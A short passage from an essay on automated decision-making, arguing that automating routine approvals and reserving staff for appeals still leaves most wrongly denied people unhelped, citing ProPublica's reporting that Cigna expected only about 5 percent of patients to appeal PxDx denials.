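None of these benefits requires a person to look at every case before the machine acts. A company could automate routine approvals and assign its staff to appeals and unusual cases, much as British law now permits. But people would then have to complain before anyone helped them. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so even a good appeals service would not have reached the other 95 percent.
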